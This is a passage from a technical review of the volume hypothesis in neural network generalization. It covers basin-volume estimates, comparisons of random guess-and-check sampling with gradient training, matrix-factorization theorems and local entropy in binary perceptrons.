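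The shape of the region is unknown for a real network, so Scherlis and Belrose choose $P$ from estimates of the curvature. The Adam optimizer already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, so using it requires no extra computation. In a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, this average worked about as well as the exact curvature along each weight. The full Hessian should have worked even better, but it hardly improved on ordinary sampling. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

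They also replace ordinary volume, which is often infinite, with probability under the Gaussian distribution that initializes the weights. For example, if a pixel is blank in every image used for the measurement, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the outputs. This probability is the region's prior mass, with the initialization distribution as the prior.

Finally, they set the threshold on how much the network's behavior changes instead of on its loss. A perturbed network counts as inside the region if the relative entropy between its outputs and the original's averages less than 0.01 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). This excludes networks that fit the training data equally well but make different predictions. It also requires no correct labels and works at any stage of training, because the original network's relative entropy to itself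 is always zero.

### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the probability of drawing the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, from its own initialization distribution is about

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^{8}}}.$$

That is about 12 orders of magnitude for each of its roughly 31 million weights. Some of this improbability may come from how far training moved the weights rather than from the narrowness of the region. For a weight five initial standard deviations from zero, the prior density is more than five orders of magnitude lower than at zero. The true probability may also be much higher than the estimate, which is in effect a lower bound, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know how close it is. On the other hand, they compared outputs on only 20 passages of text, so the region may include networks that behave differently on other text.

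The local volume dropped sharply at the start of Pythia's training and then declined smoothly. The number of bits needed to pick out a region is the negative base-2 logarithm of its prior mass, so Scherlis and Belrose interpret the decline as the network becoming more complex as it learns.

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning test on CIFAR-10 with ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned network ended with the smaller volume, with or without importance sampling. The difference also appeared when they measured volume on the ordinary training images, where the two networks' behavior was indistinguishable. Earlier in training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's at around 30,000 steps, when its validation and poison losses also diverged. They suggest that poisoning at first slowed the network's learning.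 Volume is therefore a poor guide to generalization when one network has learned less than the other.

### More data gives better solutions with less volume

The poisoning tests have a possible confound. A poisoned network must fit extra examples that an ordinary network doesn't have to, and this could shrink its basin whether or not those examples harm generalization. For comparison, Fan and colleagues measured what happens when the extra examples have correct labels.

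They used the original estimator with 500 directions and a loss threshold of 0.1, or 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where losses are much smaller. They scaled each direction to the size of the network's own weights in each layer or filter, which reduces the effect of rescaling layers. This scaling means that their volumes are not prior masses under a single fixed prior, but the main trends were the same without it. The trends were also the same with only 50 directions or a stricter threshold.

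Fan and colleagues compared two networks on the loss landscape of 60 MNIST digits. The network trained only on those digits had a larger basin than the one trained on all 60,000, which was far more accurate. This held whether they compared the longest, average or shortest distances.

Correct extra data therefore shrinks basins too, so poisoning probably shrinks them partly by giving the network more to fit. But wrongly labeled examples shrank them more than the same number of correct ones, and adding about 3% was enough to have a noticeable effect. Fan and colleagues conclude that most small basins generalize badly, while a few generalize better than any large one. But when they kept the training set fixed and varied the batch size, larger volumes were associated with higher test accuracy. The relationship between volume and generalization therefore depends on what made the volumes differ.

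They also measured each network on the landscape of its own training set. On image data, the longest distance $r_{\max}$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$, over a thousandfold range:

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha}.$$

| Data and network | $\alpha$ | $r_{\max}$ left after 1,000 times more data | Test accuracy with 0.1% and 100% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 28% | 67.5%, 97.7% |
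| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 55% | 70.5%, 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.34 | 10% | 19.7%, 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.23 | 20% | 23.0%, 75.5% |

The fully connected MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so a fall in distance to 28% shrinks the volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. The threshold applies to the mean loss, so this shrinkage doesn't come just from adding more terms to a sum. Convolutional networks, which suit images better, lost less volume and were more accurate. But the exponent depends on the method. For the fully connected MNIST network, it changed from −0.18 to −0.26 with a threshold of 0.01, and to −0.09 when directions were not scaled.

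Neither Swiss-roll classification nor modular arithmetic showed a power law. These were also the two tasks in which training sometimes reached a smaller basin than the ones found with larger training sets, but the differences were about as large as the variation between random seeds. For the Swiss roll, changing the loss threshold could change which basin looked larger.

Fan and colleagues also observed grokking in modular arithmetic. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500 barely changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose sharply and volume fell steadily throughout. Cullen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the learning coefficient fell as their networks generalized, which would suggest a simpler solution. Both findings can be right, because a basin can have a lower coefficient and still be smaller at a given tolerance. But they show that saying training tends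 toward larger volumes is different from saying it tends toward lower learning coefficients.

### Parts of a basin that straight lines miss

The estimator counts only weights that a straight line from the trained network can reach without crossing the threshold. These weights form a star domain. The estimator can therefore leave out much of a curved region. In the one-unit network $f(x) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(wx)$, for example, the weights with $aw$ between 0.95 and 1.05 form a curved valley. Under standard Gaussian priors, straight lines from $(1, 1)$ reach about two thirds of the valley's prior mass. Straight lines from $(10, 0.1)$, in the same valley, reach nearly a billion times less mass than those from $(1, 1)$.

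The difference in this example comes entirely from the Gaussian measure. Fan and colleagues show that the ordinary area visible from each point along this valley is the same. But this depends on the unit having one incoming and one outgoing weight. If the unit had ten incoming weights, doubling them and halving the outgoing weight would multiply the visible volume by $2^{10}/2 = 512$ without changing the function.

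In larger networks, low-loss regions often curve too. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the loss is often much higher at the midpoint of the straight line between two independently trained networks, even where a curved path of low loss connects them. The volume the estimator misses depends on how wide these paths are. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the curvature of the loss typically rises along the paths with distance from the trained solutions, which would make the paths narrow.

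*Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (2024) conjectures that sufficiently wide networks have special solutions from which straight, low-loss paths lead to every other solution SGD can reach, once the hidden units are reordered to match. Even if this is true, an ordinary trained network may not be one of these special solutions.

One can sample from all the weights at a given distance from the trained network instead of using straight lines. *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks* (Bae and Jeong, 2026) does this with sequential Monte Carlo, which starts from a broad sample and gradually concentrates it on weights with low loss. Bae and Jeong checked the method on a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights. As the number of weights grew from 40 to 320, the estimates approached a theoretical curve for the limit of infinitely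 many weights.

They then trained networks with 2,461 weights to separate odd from even digits in 512 MNIST images, after flipping a fraction of the labels. With more flipped labels, the low-loss volume shrank faster close to the trained network. With the most flipped labels, the share of each shell with low loss rose again over a range of intermediate distances. Comparing two solutions can therefore give different results at different distances. These measurements also partially count weights with a somewhat higher loss, so at larger distances they include some that don't fit the data.

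### How many basins there are

Local volume also does not show how many similar basins exist elsewhere. If each basin of one kind is $10^{1{,}000}$ times as large as each basin of another kind, but there are $10^{2{,}000}$ times as many of the smaller basins, the smaller basins hold far more volume in total. Fan and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for their exceptions, the Swiss-roll and modular arithmetic tasks, where training may find small basins because there are so many of them.

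The number of copies of a network that differ only in the order of the hidden units usually cancels in a comparison, as in MacKay's estimate. But the number of basins whose networks compute different functions with similar accuracy doesn't cancel, and it is unknown.

Casiulis and Martiniani can count regions of attraction by dividing the total volume by the average volume of a region, because the regions fill the whole space. The average has to correct for the fact that random starting points land in large regions more often than in small ones. Low-loss basins fill only a tiny and unknown fraction of weight space, so counting them this way also requires an estimate of their total volume. Pakman and colleagues stress the difference between total volume and the volume of individual regions. They define the volume hypothesis in terms of the total volume of solutions that generalize well, whereas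 Scherlis and Belrose, and Fan and colleagues, measure individual regions of low loss or similar behavior.

Even total volumes would not settle what training finds. For two sets of solutions $A$ and $B$, Scherlis and Belrose write the log odds that training ends in one or the other as

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \ln\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \ln\frac{\bar f_A}{\bar f_B}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is prior mass under the initialization, and $\bar f$ is the average factor by which training has raised the probability density within a set. Exact posterior sampling would make the last term zero for sets with the same training loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and propose the weaker hypothesis that the volume term is the larger of the two. Measuring volume around trained networks provides no information about the last term, so to study it they suggest estimating the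 prior mass of the initial weights from which training reaches a given behavior.

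## Random sampling compared with gradient training

To test more directly whether training follows prior mass, researchers draw random weights from the prior, keep those that fit the training data, and compare the resulting networks with networks trained by gradient descent on the same data.

### Guess and check as a draw from the posterior

Let $S$ be the set of weights that fit the training data, and let $\mu(S)$ be its prior mass. To stop at draw $t$ in some region $R$ of $S$, guess and check must miss $S$ on the first $t-1$ draws from the prior and then hit $R$. Adding up the probabilities for all values of $t$ gives

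$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \left(1-\mu(S)\right)^{t-1}\mu(R) = \frac{\mu(R)}{\mu(S)}.$$

This is the prior conditioned on fitting the data, so each run produces one exact posterior sample under a likelihood that is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. With numerical outputs, an exact fit usually has probability zero, so $S$ is instead the set of weights with a training loss below a small tolerance.

Random sampling takes $1/\mu(S)$ draws on average. If random networks assigned labels uniformly and independently, fitting 32 images from two classes would take about 4 billion draws, and fitting 600 images from ten classes would take $10^{600}$. Real networks do not label images independently, but the number of draws still grows too fast for all but the smallest tasks. Larger experiments need an approximation or a more efficient way to count.

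### Three versions of the volume hypothesis

To explain the success of SGD, the volume hypothesis needs an added claim about training, and researchers have tested at least three:

- Exact sampling: training finds weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability.
- Fair choice between basins: training ends in each basin as often as the posterior would, but may favor particular points within it.
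- Equal accuracy: typical solutions from guess and check generalize as well as trained ones, whether or not they are the same solutions.

Suppose basin P holds 90% of the prior mass of the fitting weights and basin Q holds 10%. If 90% of training runs end in P, always at the point nearest zero, training selects basins in proportion to their prior mass but does not sample the posterior. If half the runs end in each basin, training selects Q more often than its prior mass warrants. Training can still match the accuracy of random sampling if P and Q generalize equally well.

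Exact sampling implies the other two claims, but the analysis by He and colleagues counts against it, since training all the layers of a very wide network does not produce a posterior sample. Most experiments therefore bear on the weaker claims. Similar accuracy supports only the last claim, because two methods can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs. A clear difference in accuracy rules out both the last claim and exact sampling. It also rules out a fair choice between basins, unless accuracy varies within a basin.

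### Comparing probabilities function by function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training finds each function with the probability the posterior assigns to it. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to separate even from odd MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$ functions, or about $10^{30}$. They trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, and recorded how often each function appeared.

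Guess and check is impossible with 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process. As the layers of a random network get wider, its outputs at any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the architecture determines the covariances. Conditioning a Gaussian on the training labels requires only linear algebra. Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples of the conditioned outputs at the test images and labeled each image by the sign of its output.

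The Gaussian process and SGD agreed closely, with average test errors of 1.61% and 1.88%. Both methods found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 99.96% of the posterior probability and 97.70% of the SGD runs. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the probabilities the two methods gave each function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. An average function that fits the training data has a probability of only about $10^{-30}$.

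This agreement is less surprising than 913 separate matches would be, because Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. A function's probability is therefore roughly a product of error rates for single images, and the two methods mainly agree about how hard each image is. The agreement is still evidence that the methods share more than their overall accuracy, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

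The correlation also held for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. It was often weaker with cross-entropy loss, which required a further approximation to estimate the posterior probabilities. With cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimizer, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and then quadrupling the learning rate reduced it to 2.14%. The posterior does not depend on the batch size or the learning rate, so it cannot explain these differences.

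### When the prior is less decisive

Mingard and colleagues argue that if basins differ in volume by many orders of magnitude, the sizes of their regions of attraction should roughly follow those volumes, because other influences are too small to reverse the order. They compare training to the evolution of RNA, which reaches folded shapes roughly in proportion to the number of sequences that produce them, even though it does not run long enough to reach equilibrium.

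This argument predicts worse agreement when the prior distinguishes less sharply between functions, and an experiment with wrong labels supports this. After Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, the average error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. So training still found nearly all the functions with high posterior probability, but most runs ended at functions with very little. With clean labels, agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

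Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian-process approximation requires infinite width, as do Pakman and colleagues. Mingard and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that they used wide layers and that earlier work found the approximation accurate for the priors of finite networks. The main comparison is also limited because it treats the labels as numerical targets with Gaussian noise, so its posterior is not exactly the one sampled by guess and check. In online comments, Mingard says it is an open question whether the match extends to large architectures and data sets, where the calculation becomes much harder.

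### Guess and check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks by guess and check and proposed the volume hypothesis to explain the results. They drew every weight of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1, repeating until the network correctly classified 2 to 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network had more than 10,000 weights and could fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test examples. Yet the networks found this way were about as accurate on test images as SGD-trained networks with a similar training loss.

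The condition "with a similar training loss" is important. Scaling up the weights of a network that already fits the data lowers its cross-entropy, so Chiang and colleagues normalized each layer's weights before computing the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss and compared accuracy within each bin. In their presentation of the work, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most guess-and-check solutions have higher losses.

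Comparing random and trained networks only at similar loss can hide a large difference between their typical solutions. Suppose networks in a high-loss bin are 80% accurate and those in a low-loss bin are 95% accurate, whichever method produced them. If 90% of random networks fall in the high-loss bin and 90% of trained networks fall in the low-loss bin, random networks average 81.5% accuracy and trained networks average 93.5%. Training does better overall because it finds low-loss solutions more often, even though the two methods are equally accurate within each bin.

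Chiang and colleagues also tried larger training sets and more classes, using two searches that do not compute gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes near the best solution so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD. These searches move step by step from a starting point, so they don't sample the prior, and Chiang and colleagues say the results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

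### Initialization and loss normalization

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and attributed the similarity mainly to a poor initialization for SGD. Rescaling a layer doesn't change the labels their networks predict, so the scale of the prior doesn't affect guess and check, but SGD is very sensitive to the scale of its initial weights. Initial weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradients become tiny as soon as every training image is on the correct side of the boundary. SGD then barely changes the weights, and the boundary stays close to some of the images.

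They generated 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang's initialization, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With better-scaled initial weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same. The better-scaled schemes included Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales each layer's weights to keep signals at a similar size throughout the network.

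In another experiment, they started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit the 16 training images perfectly, but SGD raised their mean test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. SGD therefore moved them from typical solutions that fit the training data to better ones that occupy much less volume. This is strong evidence against the equal-accuracy claim for this task.

But the prior still explains a lot. Random labels would be right about half the time, and a typical network that fits the 16 images is right more than 80% of the time. A trained network makes nearly four fifths fewer errors than that typical network.

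Peleg and Hein also dispute Chiang's finding that guess and check improves as networks get wider. That comparison normalizes the loss by dividing a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). Peleg and Hein instead divide by an estimate of the largest rate at which the output changes with the input, which is more closely related to the distance between an image and the decision boundary. Within a fixed bin of normalized loss, guess and check improved with width under the first normalization but got worse under theirs. They therefore rely mainly on average accuracy, which needs no normalization.

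By that measure, widening the network improved SGD but barely affected guess and check. The probability that a random network fits the data also stayed about the same. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, while SGD either stayed the same or got worse, depending on the task. So in these experiments the benefit of width came from training, and the harm from depth came from the architecture. All the main comparisons used two classes and at most 32 training images, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth hurts when there is enough data.

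### When typical solutions beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, obtained the opposite result. They used methods from molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of particles, to estimate the volume of weight space that corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. Entropy here means the logarithm of that volume, so at a given training loss, a random draw would most likely have the test performance with the highest entropy. They restricted the weights to a bounded region, which corresponds to a uniform prior over it.

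Their tasks included points on a spiral, house prices, polymer data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with 250 training images and a network of 362 parameters, they compared solutions at a training loss of about 0.04. Typical solutions classified about 76% of test images correctly, while SGD solutions classified about 68% correctly. In most experiments, high-entropy solutions did at least as well as SGD solutions.

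The advantage faded in the widest network, which had width 1,000 and learned a regression task with 40 points on a spiral. Yang and colleagues trained this network with Adam instead of SGD, so the optimizer may explain part of the change.

Like Chiang's bins, the comparison holds the training loss fixed, so it tests whether SGD finds better solutions than a random draw that fits the data equally well. It leaves out any benefit SGD gains from reaching a lower loss, which was the main benefit in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

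### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau algorithm

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results conflict because the training sets differ in size. To test intermediate sizes, they needed to know how typical solutions perform on data sets far too large for guess and check. They used networks whose weights are all either −1 or 1, with a uniform prior, so that volume can be measured by counting weight settings. Binary weights also remove the normalization problem, because a layer cannot be scaled up. Let $g(A, Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The value of $Q$ that maximizes $g$ at perfect training accuracy is the test accuracy that guess and check would most likely reach.

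Direct sampling would almost never find a network that fits the data. The Wang-Landau algorithm, which physicists developed to count the states of a system at each energy level, instead takes a random walk that visits rare and common accuracies equally often. If the counts were known, a step from accuracies $(A, Q)$ to $(A', Q')$ could be accepted with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right).$$

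For example, suppose a million settings have a test accuracy of 60% and ten have 90%. The walk always accepts a proposed step into the rare group, but accepts a proposed step back only once in 100,000 tries. It therefore spends half its time in each group.

The counts are what we want to find, so the algorithm estimates them during the walk:

1. Start with all the counts equal and a factor $f = e$.
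2. Propose flipping a few weights, and accept or reject the change using the current counts.
3. Multiply the count for the resulting pair of accuracies by $f$, which discourages further visits to it.
4. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace $f$ with $\sqrt{f}$, clear the record of visits and continue.

As $f$ approaches 1, the corrections shrink and the estimates converge to the true ratios. Pakman and colleagues stopped when $\ln f$ reached $2^{-17}$, after 17 reductions. They divided the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighboring walks exchange networks. The longest run took 645 hours and almost a billion steps per walk.

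The experiments used three convolutional networks and two data sets. The base network had about 76,000 weights, the deeper one had an extra convolutional layer, and the wider one had about 152,000 weights. For comparison, the same networks were trained with a method that stores continuous weights but computes the outputs with binary ones.

| Data and network | Random sampling: 30 examples | 300 | 600 | Lead of gradient descent: 30 examples | 300 | 600 |
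|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% | 66.6% | 75.0% | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% | 70.5% | 72.9% | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% | 68.7% | 77.1% | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% | 62.0% | 68.1% | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

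Gradient descent has higher test accuracy than random sampling in every case. Its lead, in percentage points, shrinks as the training set grows, except for the deeper network on MNIST between 300 and 600 examples, where the accuracy of gradient descent also varied by several points between runs.

Full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases. The noise from small batches therefore does not explain why gradient training outperforms random sampling in these networks.

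Pakman and colleagues also found that the counts became more concentrated around their peak as the amount of training data grew. With few examples, the networks that fit them vary widely in test accuracy, so training has more opportunity to find unusually good ones. With more examples, nearly all the networks that fit them have about the same accuracy.

### Whether data set size explains the conflict

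A lead in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so it also helps to compare error rates. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rose for all three networks on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The evidence that random sampling catches up is therefore clearer for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST.

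The size of the training set also cannot explain the result of Yang and colleagues by itself. Pakman and colleagues place those experiments among the ones with large samples, but the MNIST experiment used only 250 images:

| MNIST experiment | Training images | Weights per image | Random sampling | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 250 | 1.4 | 76% | 68% |
| Pakman and colleagues, base | 300 | 253 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
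| Pakman and colleagues, wider | 600 | 253 | 77.1% | 89.0% |
| Mingard and colleagues, even or odd | 10,000 | 185 | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Typical solutions were 8 points ahead in one experiment and almost 17 points behind in the other, though both used about the same number of images. Network size may explain the difference. A network with 362 parameters has little freedom left after fitting 250 images, and gradient descent may find poor solutions in such a small network. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, where the narrowest MNIST network had only 269 parameters, narrowing the network hurt SGD but not guess and check. The fading advantage in Yang's widest network also supports this explanation.

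The number of weights per image doesn't fully explain gradient descent's lead either. The two rows from Pakman and colleagues have the same ratio, yet gradient descent leads by 16.6 points with 300 images and 11.9 with 600. The lead disappears in the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, which has a similar ratio but far more data. However, that experiment used an infinitely wide network for random sampling and an easier task with two classes, so its result isn't a simple continuation of the trend.

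Yang and colleagues used continuous weights and compared solutions at equal loss, while Pakman and colleagues used binary weights and required only that every training label be correct. Pakman and colleagues note that binary networks of moderate size differ from the models in common use. Their results support an effect of data set size within one kind of network, but the two studies' disagreement probably has more than one cause.

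### Width and depth in matrix factorization

Alexander and colleagues proved that width and depth can have opposite effects on guess and check. They studied matrix factorization, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from a few measurements, such as some of its entries. The model is a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinear activation function between them. Width is the inner dimension of the product, and depth is the number of matrices.

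Their first theorem shows that as width grows with the training data fixed, guess and check ends up no better than drawing a network at random from the prior and ignoring the data. The theorem assumes that the weights are independent, with a symmetric distribution and Kaiming scaling, and that the activation function is antisymmetric ($\phi(-x) = -\phi(x)$). Linear and tanh units satisfy this last condition, but ReLU units do not.

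A 2 × 2 matrix shows why this happens. Suppose three of its entries are known to equal 1 and the fourth is missing. If the matrix has rank one, which means that its rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry must also be 1. Now write the matrix as the product of a 2 × $k$ and a $k$ × 2 matrix with random weights, scaled so that every entry of the product has variance 1:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{m=1}^{k} u_{im}v_{mj}.$$

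With $k = 1$, the product always has rank one, so any solution that fits the three known entries gets the fourth one right. With large $k$, each entry is a sum of many independent terms. The four entries therefore approach independent Gaussians by the central limit theorem, so knowing three gives almost no information about the fourth. For standard Gaussian weights, the average prediction for the missing entry is then about $1/k$, with a standard deviation of about 1. At $k = 100$, the average is about 0.01, although the correct answer is 1.

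Gradient descent can do much better than guess and check in this setting. Alexander and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this is the first standard model in which guess and check is provably worse.

The theorem is consistent with guess and check beating chance in some wide networks. In the matrix example, the missing entry is uncorrelated with the known ones under the prior, so it becomes independent of them once the entries become jointly Gaussian. In a wide ReLU network, the outputs for two similar images remain strongly correlated, which is how the Gaussian process of Mingard and colleagues could classify 98% of digits correctly. The theorem is also compatible with Buzaglo and colleagues' result that guess and check succeeds with enough examples, because here the width grows while the data stay the same.

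Alexander and colleagues prove in their second theorem that guess and check approaches perfect generalization as depth grows, falling short by at most order $1/d$ with $d$ layers. They assume linear units, a normalized Gaussian prior and a target matrix of rank one. Normalization matters because, without it, the size of the product of the weight matrices varies over more orders of magnitude as layers are added.

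Depth helps here because a product of many random matrices is close to rank one. Each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and the differences accumulate. A 2 × 2 matrix has two singular values, the amounts by which it stretches its two principal directions. When the matrices have independent standard Gaussian entries, each additional layer typically halves the product's smaller singular value relative to the larger one, so after 10 layers the ratio is around one in a thousand. The three known entries then almost determine the fourth, and guess and check gives an answer close to 1.

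This preference helps only because the target has rank one. If the missing entry were 5, the matrix would have rank two, and a deep product would still most likely give an answer near 1.

Alexander and colleagues found the same contrast between width and depth in experiments on matrix factorization. Image classifiers behaved differently. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, width hardly affected guess and check, but depth made it worse. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, random sampling usually improved slightly with width, and depth had mixed effects. The two theorems also assume different priors, so they cannot be combined to predict the effect of making a network both wider and deeper.

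## Perceptron models in which algorithms find rare solutions

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check can generalize worse than gradient descent. In the binary perceptron, the contrast between random sampling and practical training is sharper, because almost every solution is of a kind that successful algorithms avoid. The model has $N$ weights, each either +1 or −1, and labels an input $\xi$ by the sign of $w \cdot \xi$. The training set consists of $\alpha N$ random patterns $\xi^\mu$ with random labels $y^\mu = \pm 1$, where $\alpha$ is the pattern density. A weight setting is a solution if all its stabilities,

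$$\Delta^\mu = \frac{y^\mu\, w\cdot\xi^\mu}{\sqrt N},$$

are positive. Random labels leave nothing to generalize, but they make it possible to calculate how many solutions there are and how they are arranged when $N$ is large. The prior is uniform, so the prior mass of a set of solutions is their number divided by $2^N$.

### How many patterns the weights can fit

Any one weight setting has an even chance of classifying a random pattern correctly, so the mean number of solutions is $2^{(1-\alpha)N}$. With 1,000 weights and $\alpha = 0.9$, the mean is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, yet almost every training set has no solution. The mean is this large because a few training sets have enormous numbers of solutions.

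Physicists therefore average the logarithm of the number of solutions $Z$, which describes a typical training set. They use the replica method, based on the identity

$$\langle \ln Z\rangle = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{\langle Z^n\rangle - 1}{n}.$$

Physicists calculate $\langle Z^n\rangle$ for whole numbers $n$ and then extend the formula to $n = 0$, a step that has no general proof. Krauth and Mézard used this method in 1989 to predict that solutions exist up to a density of about 0.833. Ding and Sun proved the lower bound in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) proves a matching upper bound. Both proofs depend on numerical conditions about explicit functions.

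### Typical solutions are isolated

Guess and check returns a typical solution, meaning one drawn uniformly from all solutions. In *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (2014), Huang and Kabashima used the replica method to analyze the surroundings of typical solutions. At every positive density, reaching the nearest other solution requires flipping a fixed fraction of the weights. This fraction grows with the density and reaches about 22% at capacity.

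To see why, suppose we flip a small fraction $d$ of the weights. The number of ways to do this grows roughly as $e^{N d\ln(1/d)}$. The flips shift each stability by a random amount of about $2\sqrt d$. A typical solution has many stabilities close to zero, so a share of the patterns proportional to $\sqrt d$ could become misclassified, and the probability that all of them stay correctly classified falls as $e^{-c\alpha N\sqrt d}$ for some constant $c$. When $d$ is small, $\sqrt d$ is much larger than $d\ln(1/d)$ (0.01 compared with 0.0009 at $d = 0.0001$), so probably none of the nearby settings fits all the patterns.

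Isolation has been proved only for a variant, the symmetric binary perceptron, which requires $|w\cdot\xi^\mu| \le \kappa\sqrt N$ for every pattern. According to *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), two papers from 2021 proved that all but a vanishing fraction of the symmetric model's solutions are isolated at every positive density. Researchers widely believe the same is true of the standard model but have not proved it.

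Many simple learning algorithms find solutions efficiently, even though isolated solutions should be very hard to find. *Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) compares the landscape to a golf course and notes that Monte Carlo algorithms designed to sample it fairly get stuck. As *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (2013) points out, solutions in small networks may not be strictly isolated. This partly explains why the simple algorithms succeed, but they also succeed in large networks.

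### Local entropy and rare clusters

Baldassi and four co-authors resolved the puzzle in *Subdominant dense clusters allow for simple learning* (2015). They found that the binary perceptron also has dense clusters of solutions, which are exponentially rarer than the isolated ones. To find the clusters, they used local entropy, the logarithm of the number of solutions near a given weight setting. If $\mathcal N(w,d)$ is the number of solutions that differ from $w$ in at most a fraction $d$ of the weights, the local entropy per weight is

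$$S(w,d) = \frac{1}{N}\ln \mathcal N(w,d).$$

If $w$ is an isolated solution and $d$ is small, $w$ is the only solution counted, so $S = 0$. Inside a dense cluster, $S$ is close to its maximum, the value it would have if every nearby setting were a solution.

Malatesta (2025), in *High-dimensional manifold of solutions in neural networks*, explains how the 2015 paper replaced uniform sampling with a distribution that weights each setting by $e^{yNS(w,d)}$. Suppose there are $e^{0.3N}$ isolated solutions with $S = 0$ and $e^{0.1N}$ clustered solutions with $S = 0.05$. With $N = 1{,}000$ network weights, a uniform draw returns a clustered solution with probability about $10^{-87}$. After reweighting, the isolated solutions have a total weight of $e^{0.3N}$ and the clustered solutions have $e^{(0.1+0.05y)N}$, so clustered solutions dominate once $y$ exceeds 4.

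Local entropy depends on the training data, so this reweighting is not a change of prior. Local entropy counts a solution's neighbors as well as the solution itself, whereas the posterior gives all solutions of the binary perceptron equal probability.

If $y$ is a whole number, $e^{yNS}$ equals $\mathcal N(w,d)^y$, the number of ways to choose $y$ solutions near $w$, allowing repeats. One can therefore favor high local entropy with replicated training, which trains $y$ copies of a network at once and pulls them towards a common center. As the pull grows stronger, the copies can all keep a low loss only if they gather in a region where many nearby settings fit the data.

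Entropy-SGD, which Chaudhari and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the same idea to a single network with continuous weights. Instead of minimizing the training loss $L$, it maximizes

$$F(w) = \ln\int e^{-L(w') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w'\rVert^2}\,dw',$$

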